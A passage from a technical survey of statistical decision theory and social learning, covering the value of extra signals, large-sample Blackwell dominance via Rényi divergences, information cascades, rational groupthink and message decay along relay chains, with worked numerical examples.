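After 100 readings, one more reading can be worth 0.0024 to a decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 if the mean can be any number. If the mean is known to be either 0 or 1, such a decision maker can expect to gain at most 0.0000003, even from being told which it is.

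With a continuous state, the worst-case gap from full information, called the deficiency, stays at its maximum however large the number of signals n, because some decision maker needs to know θ more precisely than n signals allow. Helgeland reports this theorem of Torgersen's, which applies to any uncountable set of states whose signal distributions all have densities with respect to a common measure.

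This nearly forces the 1/n rate. If the worst-case values of successive observations had a finite sum, the experiments with n signals would converge to a limit as n grows. That limit would have to be full information, because the experiments approach full information on any finite set of states. But their distance from full information over all states never shrinks, so the sum must be infinite. The worst-case value therefore cannot fall exponentially, or as fast as 1/nᵃ for any a > 1.

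Moscarini and Smith's explanation accounts for part of the difference. For a continuous state and squared error, one more signal is worth about 1/n², while for the worst-case decision maker it is worth about 1/n. Her problem changes with the sample size, because she must name an interval that shrinks as n grows. In the 1979 version of the paper, Helgeland suspected that decision problems "of little practical interest" determine the deficiency, and gave estimating a coin's bias under squared error as an example where the gain is of order 1/n².

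The deficiency is still useful to a planner who must collect data before anyone has decided how to use them, as Helgeland suggested. At a price of 0.0001 per reading, a further normal reading could be worth its price to some buyer until the sample reaches about 2,400, while the buyer with squared-error loss stops at 99.

### Fisher information

For a decision maker with a fixed prior and a smooth loss, Baker replaces the Chernoff index with *Fisher information*, I(θ), which measures how quickly the signal's distribution changes with the state θ. It is the average squared slope of the signal's log density with respect to θ. Two states a small distance δ apart have Chernoff information of about I(θ)·δ²/8.

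In large samples the best action is approximately normally distributed around the right one, with variance 1/(n·I(θ)). If the loss curves upwards from zero at the right action with second derivative l″(θ), then

gap(n) ≈ (1/2n) · average of l″(θ)/I(θ) over the prior.

For normal readings and squared error, I = 1 and l″ = 2, so the gap is about 1/n. For an urn whose share g of green balls is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, I(g) = 1/(g(1 − g)), and the formula gives 1/(6n), compared with an exact value of 1/(6(n+2)).

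Payoffs affect the number of signals worth buying more here than with finitely many states. Quadrupling the loss from every error doubles that number when it is large, whereas with two normal means it would add about 11 readings. The formula applies only when the loss is smooth at the right action, which excludes absolute error. With absolute error, the gap in the normal example is 0.80/√(n+1).

Baker's buyers also combine sources differently when the state is continuous. Their approximate indifference curves are smooth and convex, so small price changes usually shift the proportions they buy a little. With finitely many states, those proportions stay fixed over wide ranges of prices and then jump.

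One of Baker's examples is a health official who wants to estimate the share θ of a population that has a disease. One test detects half the cases and never gives a false positive. The other detects every case but gives a false positive for half the healthy people. For squared error, 1/I(θ) is θ(2 − θ) for the first test and 1 − θ² for the second, so the first is better when the disease is rare and the second when it is common. If every share is equally likely, both average 2/3. Giving half the people one test and half the other lowers the average to 0.526, so testing 100 people this way gives as much information as testing about 127 with either test alone. With only two possible states and a large budget, one test would have been enough.

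### When the unknown is a whole function

If the unknown is a function or an entire probability distribution, learning can be slower still. Helgeland describes an example of Le Cam's in which the worst-case value of one more signal never shrinks toward zero. Each signal amounts to an infinite string of random binary digits, except that the digit in one position, the same in every signal, is always 1. The decision maker wants to find that position, and each signal eliminates about half of the remaining false ones. Suppose there are very many possible positions and she must give a shortlist just long enough to hold all those left after n + 1 signals. With n + 1 signals her shortlist is almost certain to contain the right position, but with n signals the chance is only about one half. There is such a problem for every n, so one more signal is always worth about 1/2 in some problem. The possible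 positions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so learning can be slow even without a continuum of possibilities.

Wiklund (2020), *Information in additional observations of a non-parametric experiment that is not estimable*, studies an intermediate case in which the signals are numbers between 0 and 1 and the decision maker knows only that their density is at least some fixed positive level everywhere. After n observations, one more is worth an amount of order 1/√n in the worst case. For a minimum density of 1/2, Wiklund's lower and upper bounds are 0.029/√(n+1) and 2.5/√(n+1), which establish the rate but leave the constant very uncertain.

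The upper bound uses an imitation that inserts a uniformly random number into the sequence without using the data. For the lower bound, Wiklund divides the interval into 2n cells and lets the density lean left or right in each cell independently. Each signal gives information only about the cell it lands in, and after n signals about 60% of the cells are still empty. No method can reliably estimate the whole density here, however large the sample. The worth of one more observation still goes to zero, though it would not without the minimum density.

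Cripps (2024), in *The Asymptotic Cost of Complexity*, shows how the speed of learning depends on the smoothness of the unknown function. Suppose she approximates the set of possible functions by a finite list, such that every function is within a distance ε of one on the list. The logarithm of the length of the shortest such list is the *metric entropy*. Using bounds by Yang and Barron, Cripps finds that the expected loss after n signals, for the least favourable function, is at most about

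ε² + (metric entropy at ε)/n.

A finer list lowers the first term but raises the second, because it is longer and leaves more alternatives to exclude. For functions with smoothness r, roughly their number of derivatives, the entropy grows like ε^(−1/r). Setting the two terms equal gives the best compromise, a loss of order n^(−2r/(1+2r)), and Cripps shows with a lower bound that no method does better.

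For functions with a bounded slope (r = 1), the loss falls like n^(−2/3), and for functions as jagged as the path of a Brownian motion, it falls almost like n^(−1/2). As r grows, the rate approaches the 1/n rate for finitely many unknown numbers. Halving the loss takes twice as many signals at a rate of 1/n, 2.8 times as many when r = 1, and about four times as many for Brownian paths.

In one of Cripps's applications, a manager sees a sample of a worker's past tasks, then divides the worker's effort among a continuum of tasks. The output lost by not knowing the worker's abilities shrinks at the same rate. In another application, someone must pick the subset of alternatives most likely to succeed. The payoff there depends on fine details of the function, and the guaranteed rate is much slower, n^(−1/5) instead of n^(−4/5) when r = 2. Cripps proves only an upper bound on the loss in this problem,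 so actual learning may be faster.

Cripps also derives the demand for signals at a price p, but the printed exponent appears to be a slip. Maximising 1 − K·n^(−2r/(1+2r)) − p·n, where K is a constant, gives demand proportional to (1/p)^((1+2r)/(1+4r)). The corrected exponent strengthens Cripps's conclusion that demand grows much faster than logarithmically as the price falls. With r = 1 and K = 1, the buyer orders about 200 signals at a price of 0.0001 and about 780,000 at 10⁻¹⁰.

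## Which signals are better in large samples, 1951 to 2024

Moscarini and Smith proposed ranking signals by the Chernoff index ρ, which ranks any two signals unless their indices are equal. But the sample size at which a decision maker starts to prefer the signal with the smaller ρ depends on her prior and payoffs, and there may be no sample size large enough for everyone.

For example, the machine alarm has a slightly smaller ρ than the urn, but a quiet day multiplies the odds that the machine is working by only 1.1, while a red ball multiplies them by 1.5. Suppose a decision maker starts at even odds and will run the machine only if the odds that it works reach 100,000 to 1. She needs at least 121 days, even if all of them are quiet, so a sample of 120 days or fewer is worth nothing to her. Twenty-nine red balls in a row would be enough. She prefers the alarm once the samples are large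 enough, but for every n, a decision maker whose required odds lie between 1.1ⁿ and 1.5ⁿ would still find n balls useful and n days worthless.

### Blackwell's question

In 1951 Blackwell asked whether n draws of one signal can be better than n draws of another for every prior and every decision problem when neither dominates the other in a single draw. Moscarini and Smith answered no, because the sample size needed depends on the decision problem. Their conclusion holds for the alarm and the urn, where no sample size is enough for everyone. But their reason doesn't establish it in general, because the sample sizes that different people need can still have a common upper limit.

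Examples of such pairs were in fact already in print. Erik Torgersen published some in 1970, and the statistician Charles Stein is usually credited with the first, in a 1951 manuscript. Azrieli gave a simple family in 2014, which compares two signals:

- The *patchy* signal gives no information half the time. Otherwise it points to the true state with total probability 1/2 − β and to the false one with probability β.
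- The *steady* signal always points to a state, and to the false one with probability α.

When β = 0 and α = 0.1, the patchy signal reveals the state half the time, an exception to the rule that every outcome is possible in both states. With a single draw, neither signal is better for every decision. An undecided bettor wins 90% of the time with the steady signal and 75% with the patchy one, but someone who needs to be 95% sure before changing her action gains nothing from one steady draw.

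After n patchy draws she either knows the state or, with probability 1/2ⁿ, knows nothing new. In the second case she acts on her prior, and her expected loss is the cheaper of the two mistakes, each weighted by the probability of its state. The steady signal compares best with this when the two weighted costs are equal. So if the patchy sample is at least as good for an undecided bettor with equal stakes, it is at least as good for everyone, and we only have to compare her chances of losing:

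| Draws n | Patchy signal | Steady signal | Does the patchy sample dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.100 | no |
| 5 | 0.0156 | 0.0086 | no |
| 6 | 0.0078 | 0.0086 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0039 | 0.0027 | no |
| 8 | 0.0020 | 0.0027 | yes |
| 9 | 0.00098 | 0.00089 | no |
| 10 | 0.00049 | 0.00089 | yes |
| 11 | 0.00024 | 0.00030 | yes |

With ten or more draws, the patchy sample is better for every prior and every decision problem. With fewer, this is true at some sample sizes but not others, because an even-numbered steady draw has no value to an undecided bettor, while every patchy draw has some.

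The same thing can happen when no outcome reveals the state. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.305, two patchy draws dominate two steady ones, but three patchy draws do not dominate three steady ones. The undecided bettor loses 27.5% of the time with two patchy draws and 30.5% with two steady ones. She loses 22.6% of the time with three patchy draws and 22.2% with three steady ones.

Azrieli proved that dominance in large samples is a weaker condition than Blackwell's order and a stronger one than the ranking by ρ. A signal that dominates another in a single draw also does so in every larger sample, and a signal that dominates in large samples can't have the larger ρ. The patchy and steady signals show that one signal can dominate another in large samples without dominating it in a single draw. The alarm and the urn show that one signal can rank above another by ρ without dominating it in large samples.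 Azrieli left open how to recognise dominance in large samples from the single signals.

### Rényi divergences

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, answered this for two states. Their condition uses a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For any t > 0 other than 1, the *Rényi divergence* of a signal in state H is

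R_H(t) = log[∫ f(x|H)ᵗ · f(x|L)¹⁻ᵗ dx] / (t − 1),

and R_L(t) is the same with the states exchanged. At t = 1 the formula has a limit, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. As t grows, R_H(t) rises towards the largest log-likelihood ratio in favour of H that the signal can produce. Small values of t therefore reflect how much the two distributions overlap, and large values reflect the strongest evidence a single draw can give. For the urn, the divergence is 0.041 at t = 1/2, 0.081 at t = 1 and 0.405 in the limit. For a Gaussian reading it is t/2 and has no upper limit.

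Rényi divergences add up across independent signals, so n draws of a signal have n times the divergence of one. If one signal has a higher divergence than another at some order t, n draws of it also have a higher divergence at t than n draws of the other.

The Chernoff index uses only part of this curve. The Hellinger transform h(t) from Chernoff's bound satisfies −log h(t) = (1 − t)·R_L(t) for t between 0 and 1, so

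C = −log ρ = maximum over t in (0, 1) of (1 − t)·R_L(t).

Starting from R_H gives the same number. Ranking two signals by ρ almost always gives an answer because it compares one number for each signal. Dominance requires one signal to have the higher divergence along the entire curve.

The theorem of Mu and colleagues concerns *bounded* signals, whose log-likelihood ratio never goes beyond some fixed limit in either direction. It also assumes that the two signals have different largest log-likelihood ratios and different smallest ones. Under these conditions, the first signal dominates the second in large samples if and only if

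R_H(t) and R_L(t) are both higher for the first signal, for every t > 0.

The comparison has to hold in both states. Mu and colleagues give an example of two signals where the first has the higher R_H at every t but the lower R_L at every t above 2. The alarm already fails this test against the urn at t = 1 in state L, where its divergence is 0.071 and the urn's is 0.081.

### Why the condition is necessary

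For every t there is a decision problem in which the signal with the higher divergence is worth more. For t = 2, Chade and Schlee's project will do, in which an investor chooses the scale a and receives 2a in state H and 2a − a² in state L. With an even prior, the value of n draws of any signal is

V(n) = 1.5 + 0.5 · exp(n·R_H(2)).

If the first signal has the lower divergence at t = 2, this investor prefers the second at every sample size, so the first can never dominate. Similar decision problems exist for every other t and for the other state.

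Moscarini and Smith's ranking does not cover these decision problems because they have infinitely many actions. If we extended the ranking to require agreement from decision makers with infinitely many actions too, it would coincide with dominance in large samples, except for the borderline pairs that the theorem excludes. For all other pairs, if each decision maker has some sample size beyond which she prefers the first signal, then one sample size works for all of them.

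### Why the condition is sufficient

The other half of the proof has to find a sample size that works for every decision maker at once. With two states it is enough to consider problems with two actions, because any stopping value is a combination of V-shaped ones. Such a decision maker chooses B when the total log-likelihood ratio Sₙ is above some threshold a, and up to a constant factor her expected loss is

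P(Sₙ ≤ a | H) + eᵃ · P(Sₙ > a | L).

Mu and colleagues noticed that this is the probability, in state H, that Sₙ minus an independent exponential random number with mean 1 is at or below a. They call the difference the *perfected log-likelihood ratio*. One sample Blackwell-dominates another exactly when, for every a, its perfected ratio is less likely than the other's to be at or below a.

The subtraction is necessary because the plain log-likelihood ratios can't be ranked in this way. If, for every level, one signal's ratio were less likely than another's to fall below that level, its average of exp(−Sₙ) in state H would be smaller, but that average is 1 for every signal.

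What remains is to compare the chances that two sums end below a given level. Mu and colleagues show that it suffices to look at levels na with a ≥ 0, in each state, and to compare the evidence in favour of the true state. They divide these levels into ranges:

- Between the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, the law of large numbers is enough. The average evidence from the better signal is almost certainly above the level, and the average from the worse signal is almost certainly below it.
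- Below both divergences, a sample that ends under the level is a large deviation, and it must be rarer for the better signal.
- Above both, a sample that ends over the level is a large deviation, and it must be more common for the better signal.
- Beyond the strongest evidence that the worse signal can give, there is nothing to prove.

By Cramér's theorem, the exponential rates of these large deviations depend on the averages of exp(t·ℓ), which can be rewritten as Rényi divergences. Divergences of order between 0 and 1 determine the rates at low levels, and those of order above 1 determine the rates at high levels. Chernoff's index is the rate only at level zero, where both kinds of mistake have the same rate.

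The assumptions about the extremes leave a positive margin η between the rates of the two signals at every level, so the same n works for all levels. If no log-likelihood ratio exceeds b in absolute value, dominance holds for every n ≥ 8b²/η³.

### A continuous signal against a binary one

Mu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a signal that is a number s between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 in state L and 1/2 + s in state H, so high values favour H. They compare it with a binary signal that is either 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 in state L and p = 0.63 in state H.

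Neither dominates in a single draw. An undecided bettor wins 56.5% of the time with the binary signal and 56.25% with the continuous one. But the binary signal can raise an even prior to at most 0.558, while the continuous one can raise it to 0.6, so a decision maker with a threshold of 0.58 prefers the continuous signal. The Rényi divergences of the continuous signal are higher everywhere:

| t | Continuous, state L | Binary, state L | Continuous, state H | Binary, state H |
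|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| limit | 0.693 | 0.301 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

So the continuous signal dominates in large samples, and here very few draws are enough. Three continuous draws dominate three binary ones. Two continuous draws do not quite dominate two binary ones, because someone with an even prior, whose loss from wrongly choosing H is 1.28 times the loss from wrongly choosing L, does better with the binary draws, by about 0.0002 of the smaller loss. The general bound is far too cautious for this pair. The margin η has to be smaller than the difference between the Kullback-Leibler divergences, which is 0.0086 in state H, so the bound is above six million draws. Mu and colleagues say the bound is far from tight.

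Changing p shows how the three ways of ranking signals differ:

| Chance p of a 1 in state H | Which dominates in a single draw? | Which dominates in large samples? | Which has the smaller ρ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | continuous | continuous | continuous |
| 0.625 to 0.644 | neither | continuous | continuous |
| 0.644 to 0.646 | neither | neither | continuous |
| 0.646 to 0.75 | neither | neither | binary |
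| 0.75 and above | binary | binary | binary |

In the third row, at p = 0.645, the investor who chooses the scale of her project values n binary draws at 1.5 + 0.5·1.0841ⁿ and n continuous draws at 1.5 + 0.5·1.0833ⁿ. She prefers the binary signal at every n, while every decision maker with finitely many actions prefers the continuous one once n is large enough. The third row covers a very narrow range of p, so for this pair the ranking by ρ is nearly as good as dominance.

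Pairs like the one in the second row are easy to find. Mu and colleagues prove that any bounded signal that can lead to at least three different beliefs dominates some binary signal in large samples but not in a single draw. The binary signal can be constructed by reducing the original signal to a report of whether the belief is above or below some cut-off, then making that report slightly more accurate. In the example, reporting whether s exceeds 1/2 gives a binary signal with p = 0.625, which is then raised slightly to 0.63.

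### The cases the theorem leaves out

When two signals have the same largest log-likelihood ratio, one can have higher Rényi divergences than the other without dominating it in large samples. Mu and colleagues show this by starting with the patchy and steady signals at β = 1/16 and α = 1/4, where the patchy one dominates in large samples. They add to both signals the same rare outcome, which is 100 times as likely in H as in L. If that outcome is rare enough, the patchy signal still has the higher divergence at every t, but it no longer dominates in large samples.

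Take a decision maker with an even prior who chooses B only if the odds of H exceed 100ⁿ⁻¹. With n draws, she needs at least n − 1 rare outcomes to choose B. If all n are rare, the two signals are equally useful to her. If exactly n − 1 are, they bring the odds exactly to her threshold, and the one ordinary draw decides her choice. She is then like an undecided bettor with a single draw, who wins 75% of the time with the steady signal and 69% with the patchy one. So she prefers the steady signal, and such a decision maker exists for every n.

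The requirement that signals be bounded is less serious. The theorem holds if only the dominated signal is bounded, so it applies when comparing a Gaussian reading with a ball or a day of the alarm. Another version covers some pairs of unbounded signals, including those whose log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed. Mu and colleagues do not know what happens when some of the divergences are infinite.

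### How many draws of one signal replace a draw of another

Even when neither signal dominates in samples of equal size, enough draws of one will dominate a smaller number of draws of the other. Mu and colleagues define the *dominance ratio* of a first signal to a second as the largest number of draws of the second that each draw of the first can replace, for every decision maker, in large samples. They prove that the dominance ratio equals the smallest ratio of the first signal's Rényi divergence to the second's, over all orders t and both states.

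For a Gaussian reading against the urn, the ratio is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals Chernoff's exchange rate of 6.12. Seven balls per reading are more than enough for an ordinary bettor with a large sample, but no number is enough for everyone, because a reading can give stronger evidence than any fixed number of balls.

The ratio for a day of the alarm ranges from 0.24 to 6.1. In large samples, alarm days dominate balls if there are more than about 4.3 days per ball, and balls dominate if there are more than 6.1 balls per day. In between, which sample is better depends on the decision maker. Chernoff's rate of 1.25 balls per day lies inside this range and applies to any one decision maker with finitely many actions, if her sample is large enough. The range is wide because the alarm gives much stronger evidence of a fault than a ball can, and much weaker evidence that the machine is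 working.

Mu and colleagues also prove that a measure of how far apart a signal's two distributions are must be a weighted combination of Rényi divergences if it adds up across independent signals, never rises when noise is added, and is finite for bounded signals. The reason is that if all of one signal's Rényi divergences are higher than another's, then for some n, n draws of the first dominate n draws of the second. The measure must then be at least as high for the n draws of the first signal, and because it adds up across draws, dividing by n gives the same ranking for single draws. They suggest using such measures to model the cost of information when each further signal costs the same.

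### When other evidence decides the ranking

Mu and colleagues show that a single draw of one signal can also come to dominate a single draw of another when the decision maker sees the same independent evidence alongside either. Apart from borderline cases, evidence that has this effect exists exactly when the first signal has the higher Rényi divergences.

Suppose a decision maker is about to receive two draws, each from either the continuous or the binary signal. She is equally likely to get two binary draws, one of each, or two continuous draws, and she will know which kinds she got. She can add one continuous or one binary draw of her own. Adding a continuous draw gives her one, two or three continuous draws out of three, while adding a binary draw gives her none, one or two. Both options include the cases with one and two, so the choice comes down to three continuous draws against three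 binary ones, and the continuous ones dominate. Without the other two draws, some people would have preferred the binary signal. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of two unranked signals is better without knowing what other evidence will be available.

### More than two states

With more than two states, Mu and colleagues found necessary conditions for dominance in large samples and conjectured that they are also sufficient. They could not prove this because the perfected log-likelihood ratio has no known counterpart in that case. With two states, all stopping values can be built from V-shaped ones, but with three or more the building blocks are too varied to list.

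Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, proved a slightly modified version of the conjecture with an algebraic method, for signals with finitely many outcomes, each possible in every state. For states 1 to d, they replace the Rényi divergence by

D(α₁, …, α_d) = log[Σ f(x|1)^α₁ · f(x|2)^α₂ · … · f(x|d)^α_d] / (largest α − 1),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and the powers add up to 1. Either all the powers are at least 0 and below 1, or one is above 1 and none of the others is positive. If the first signal has the higher D for all these powers, and also for certain limits that include the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each pair of states, it dominates in large samples. Conversely, dominance at any sample size requires every D to be at least as high.

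Powers between 0 and 1 give the extended Hellinger transform that determines multivariate Chernoff information, and comparing the states in pairs is not enough here either. Suppose three states are equally likely. The first signal reveals the true state with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives no information. The second always rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. If someone already knows that the state is one of a particular pair, the first signal identifies it with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, so the first is better for every pair. But if she only has to name a state that is not the true one, one draw of the second signal always suffices, while n draws of the first give no information with probability 0.4ⁿ. The first signal therefore does not dominate at any sample size. The theorem excludes these signals because some of their outcomes are impossible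 in some states, but after a little noise is added to both, the second still has a clear advantage when all three powers are 1/3.

The modification concerns the limit of very large powers, which picks out the strongest evidence a single outcome can give. Farooq and colleagues require the first signal to be strictly better in this limit for every combination of states, while Mu and colleagues had required this only for pairs of states. Nobody knew whether any two signals meet the weaker requirement but fail the stronger one. The later papers *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) and *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (2026) take up the remaining restrictions on the signals, as their titles indicate.

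## Learning when the signals themselves are hidden, 2018 to 2026

Every result so far assumes that the decision maker sees the signals herself. Her chance of a wrong decision then falls exponentially at the rate C, the Chernoff information of one signal. But people get much of their evidence second-hand. They see what others decided but not why, hear a story that has passed through several people, or read a rating without knowing who gave it. They then have to infer what they can about the independent signals behind that evidence.

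### People who choose one after another

Suppose people make the simple bet in turn, each seeing one private signal and all the earlier bets, but not the earlier signals. Suppose also that the signals are balls from the urn, the prior is even, and anyone who is undecided follows her own ball. Learning then soon stops. Once one colour leads by two among the balls that the bets have revealed, the next person bets on that colour whatever she draws, so neither her bet nor any later one reveals anything about the ball drawn. This is an *information cascade*, which Banerjee and, independently, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. Here the chance that everyone ends up betting on the wrong state is 4/13, or 31%. Someone far down the line wins 69% of the time, barely more than the 68% she would get from seeing five balls herself.

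If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, as Gaussian readings can, someone will eventually overrule a wrong consensus. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that in this case, with probability 1, everyone from some point on bets correctly. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, worked out how long this takes. They track the *public belief*, which is the belief of an onlooker who sees only the bets. A person bets on H if the public log-odds of H plus the log-likelihood ratio of her own signal is above zero.

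Suppose the public log-odds have reached 3, a probability of about 95% for H. The next person will bet on L only if her reading is below −2.5. The chance of that is 0.6% in state L and 0.02% in state H, so a bet on H is almost certain in both states and raises the public log-odds by only 0.006. Seeing her reading itself would have raised them by 0.5 on average in state H. A bet on L, though rare, would cut the log-odds from 3 to about −0.3.

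If everyone bets on H, the public belief reaches 99% after about 12,000 bets and 99.6% after a million. Someone who saw the readings directly would typically be 99% sure after nine of them.

When the public log-odds x are large, each further bet on H raises them by roughly the chance, in state L, that a private signal is strong enough to overrule them. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the signal, solving this as a differential equation gives the correct long-run growth:

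| Chance that a private signal overrules log-odds of x | Public log-odds after t people |
|---|---|
| about exp(−x²/2) (Gaussian readings) | √(2·log t) |
| exp(−x) | log t |
| x^(−k) | ((k+1)·t)^(1/(k+1)) |
| signals seen directly | D·t |

With k = 1/9, the log-odds grow like t^0.9. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that some signals bring the growth as close to linear as one likes, but none make it linear, because each further bet adds less as the log-odds rise. The chance of a mistake therefore never falls exponentially.

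For Gaussian readings, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues give a lower bound on the chance of a mistake, and this bound falls slightly faster than 1/t. Their other results imply a stronger bound. The public belief is well calibrated, so when its log-odds are typically √(2·log t), the bets must be wrong at least about exp(−√(2·log t)) of the time, which falls more slowly than any negative power of t.

The expected total number of mistakes is finite only if strong signals are common enough. Suppose the chance that a private signal pushes the probability of a state below q shrinks like q^α as q goes to zero. The public log-odds then grow like (1/α)·log t, and the chance that person t is wrong falls roughly like t^(−1/α). The expected total is the sum of these chances, so it is finite only if α is below 1, which agrees with a condition Rosenberg and Vieille proved in 2019.

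Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) prove in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that no planner with a finite budget can make the total finite when α is 1 or more, even if he can choose how much each person learns about earlier bets and subsidise one of the two bets. If people get precise information about the earlier bets, they ignore their own signals and their bets reveal nothing, while vague information leads to more mistakes. A subsidy for the unpopular bet would keep them responsive to their own signals, but the planner would have to offer substantial sums to infinitely many people. He would rarely have to pay, because few people take the unpopular bet, and with no limit on what he can offer, his actual spending can be as small as he likes.

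### Groups that watch one another repeatedly

People often see each other's choices repeatedly while gathering evidence of their own, as shop owners do when they watch each other's prices. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Rational Groupthink*. In every period, each of n people receives a new private signal, makes the decision that is best for that period, and then sees everyone else's decisions.

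Learning stays exponential here, because each person could learn at the rate C from her own signals alone. If the group shared its signals, the rate would be n·C. When people see only each other's decisions, Harel and colleagues prove that the rate can't exceed the smaller of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, D(H‖L) and D(L‖H), however large the group is. For Gaussian readings this ceiling is 0.5, four times the rate of one person alone. For the urn it is also about four times, and for the machine alarm 2.8 times. For Gaussian readings they also give a limit for each group size, which works out to 4n/(√n + 1)² times C:

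| People in the group | Rate if they share readings, as a multiple of C | Highest possible rate if they see only decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.31 |
| no limit | no limit | 4 |

Suppose the state is H, but by bad luck everyone starts by betting on L. To break ranks, a person needs private evidence for H that outweighs the agreement of all the others. Harel and colleagues show that the private log-odds she needs grow by a fixed amount z per period in the long run. If z were low, someone would probably have broken ranks in state H, so continued agreement would be strong evidence for L, and the requirement would rise. If z were high, agreement would be likely in either state, and the requirement would fall. For Gaussian readings the two effects balance when

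z = (n − 1)·(1/2 − z)²/2.

For eight people, z is 0.24. After 20 periods, someone whose own readings would make her about 99% sure of H may still bet on L. z rises with group size but stays below 0.5, the speed at which private log-odds typically grow in state H. If z reached 0.5, unanimity would hardly be surprising in either state, so it would provide almost no evidence.

The chance that the wrong consensus lasts for t periods falls at the rate n·z/(n − 1). Everyone is wrong while it lasts, so nobody can learn faster than that. Harel and colleagues call this *rational groupthink*. In a long-lasting wrong consensus, each person's private evidence strongly favours the truth and she sensibly ignores it, whereas someone learning alone who is still wrong after many signals has seen misleading evidence.

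They also checked that the loss appears early. In each period, n people receive weak Gaussian signals that, if pooled, would equal one Gaussian signal with means two standard deviations apart. For any fixed number of periods, the probability that everyone follows the first-period majority approaches 1 as n grows. That majority is right about 79% of the time. If people shared their signals, the group would be right 84% of the time after one period and 98% after four.

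*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) extended the result to people who see only their neighbours in a network, provided that a chain of observation links everyone to everyone else. The extension also covers people who care about the future and might make a worse choice now to learn more from others later. If signals have bounded strength, the rate of learning is at most twice the largest log-likelihood ratio that one signal can have. When each signal is right 90% of the time, 1,000 people in such a network learn no faster than ten people who share their signals. The bound is less useful for weak signals such as draws from the urn, where it allows a rate about 40 times that of one person alone.

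The proof is by contradiction. If people learned faster than the bound, their neighbours' decisions would become so much better evidence than their own signals that they would ignore the signals. Their decisions would then reveal nothing new, so learning could not be that fast.

*The Social Learning Barrier* proves that the slowest learner in a group faces such a limit even if a planner dictates everyone's behaviour. With enough people, the planner can get arbitrarily close to the limit by telling each person to follow her own signals when they are decisive and otherwise to copy the most popular choice of the previous period. The limit therefore doesn't depend on selfishness or impatience. It arises because a person who nearly always makes the right choice can't reveal much about her signals through her choices.

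In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 606 participants and the same urn of six and four balls. In each of 20 rounds, participants guessed the urn's majority colour and then saw a ball. In the last round, perfect Bayesians who saw each other's guesses but not each other's balls would be right 86% of the time in groups of four and 90% in groups of eight. If they also saw each other's balls, these figures would be 96% and over 99%.

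The real groups of eight did no better than the groups of four when they saw only guesses, but did clearly better when they also saw all the balls. Agranov and colleagues call the parallel with Harel's theorem loose, since the theorem concerns the long run. The participants were also far from perfect Bayesians. Those who saw all the balls did better if they also saw the guesses, although the guesses contained no further information. Many participants made mistakes when the two colours were nearly tied, and copying others corrected some of them.

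### Messages that pass through many people

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, studied a version of the children's game of telephone. A learner hears from many independent chains of people. Each chain starts with its own signal about the state, L or H, and has T steps, counting the original observation as the first. At each step the message gets through with probability p. If it does, an L can turn into an H, or an H into an L, each with a fixed probability. M is 1 minus the sum of these two probabilities.

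After T steps, the share of surviving messages that say H is only M^T higher in state H than in state L. Jackson and colleagues show that the number of chains the learner needs grows like

1 / (p^T · M^(2T)).

She learns the state if the number of chains grows faster than this as T increases, and ends up with her prior if it grows more slowly.

The square comes from Chernoff's rate. If both kinds of error are equally likely, a chain's Chernoff information is about p^T·M^(2T)/2 when T is large. For chains of any fixed length, the chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially with the number of chains, but the rate of decline shrinks exponentially as the chains get longer. In the next table, each step alters the message 10% of the time, and the learner has an even prior and wants at most a 1% chance of a wrong bet.

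| Steps in each chain | Accuracy of a message that arrives | Chains needed if no message is lost | Chains needed if half are lost at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 45 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 55% | 460 | 480,000 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 41,000 | 43 billion |

All this assumes that she knows how often messages change. Suppose she hears from infinitely many chains of ten steps, and 55.4% of the messages say H. She would expect this share in state H if each kind of error happens 10% of the time. But she would expect the same share in state L if 12.4% of L messages turn into H and 7.6% of H messages turn into L at each step. With chains of 20 steps, error rates of 10.2% and 9.8% in state L would produce the same share of H messages as 10% errors in state H.

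If she can't rule out such error rates, the full-information gap stops shrinking at some positive level however many chains she has, so there is no convergence rate. Jackson and colleagues prove that if she has any continuous uncertainty about the ratio of the two error rates, then in the limit of long chains she learns nothing from any number of them. Short chains are safer because fewer error rates can explain the messages. After two steps with 10% errors, 82% of the messages would say H in state H, and no error rates below one half could produce that share in state L.

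Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar problem with signals nobody knows how to read, where two people with different expectations about the signals can end up disagreeing. When the signals themselves are hidden, people can disagree even if they start with the same beliefs about everything, because only those close to the sources learn the state.

If people are more likely to pass on one message than the other, the number of messages that arrive is also evidence, but over long chains uncertainty about the error rates makes this evidence useless too. The learner could do better if she knew how far each message had travelled, since comparing messages from different distances would help her estimate the error rates. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Learning through the Grapevine* (2020), suggests limiting how many times a message can be relayed, or how many people each person can forward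 it to. The learner then receives fewer messages, but a larger share of them come from nearby.

### Signals from unknown sources

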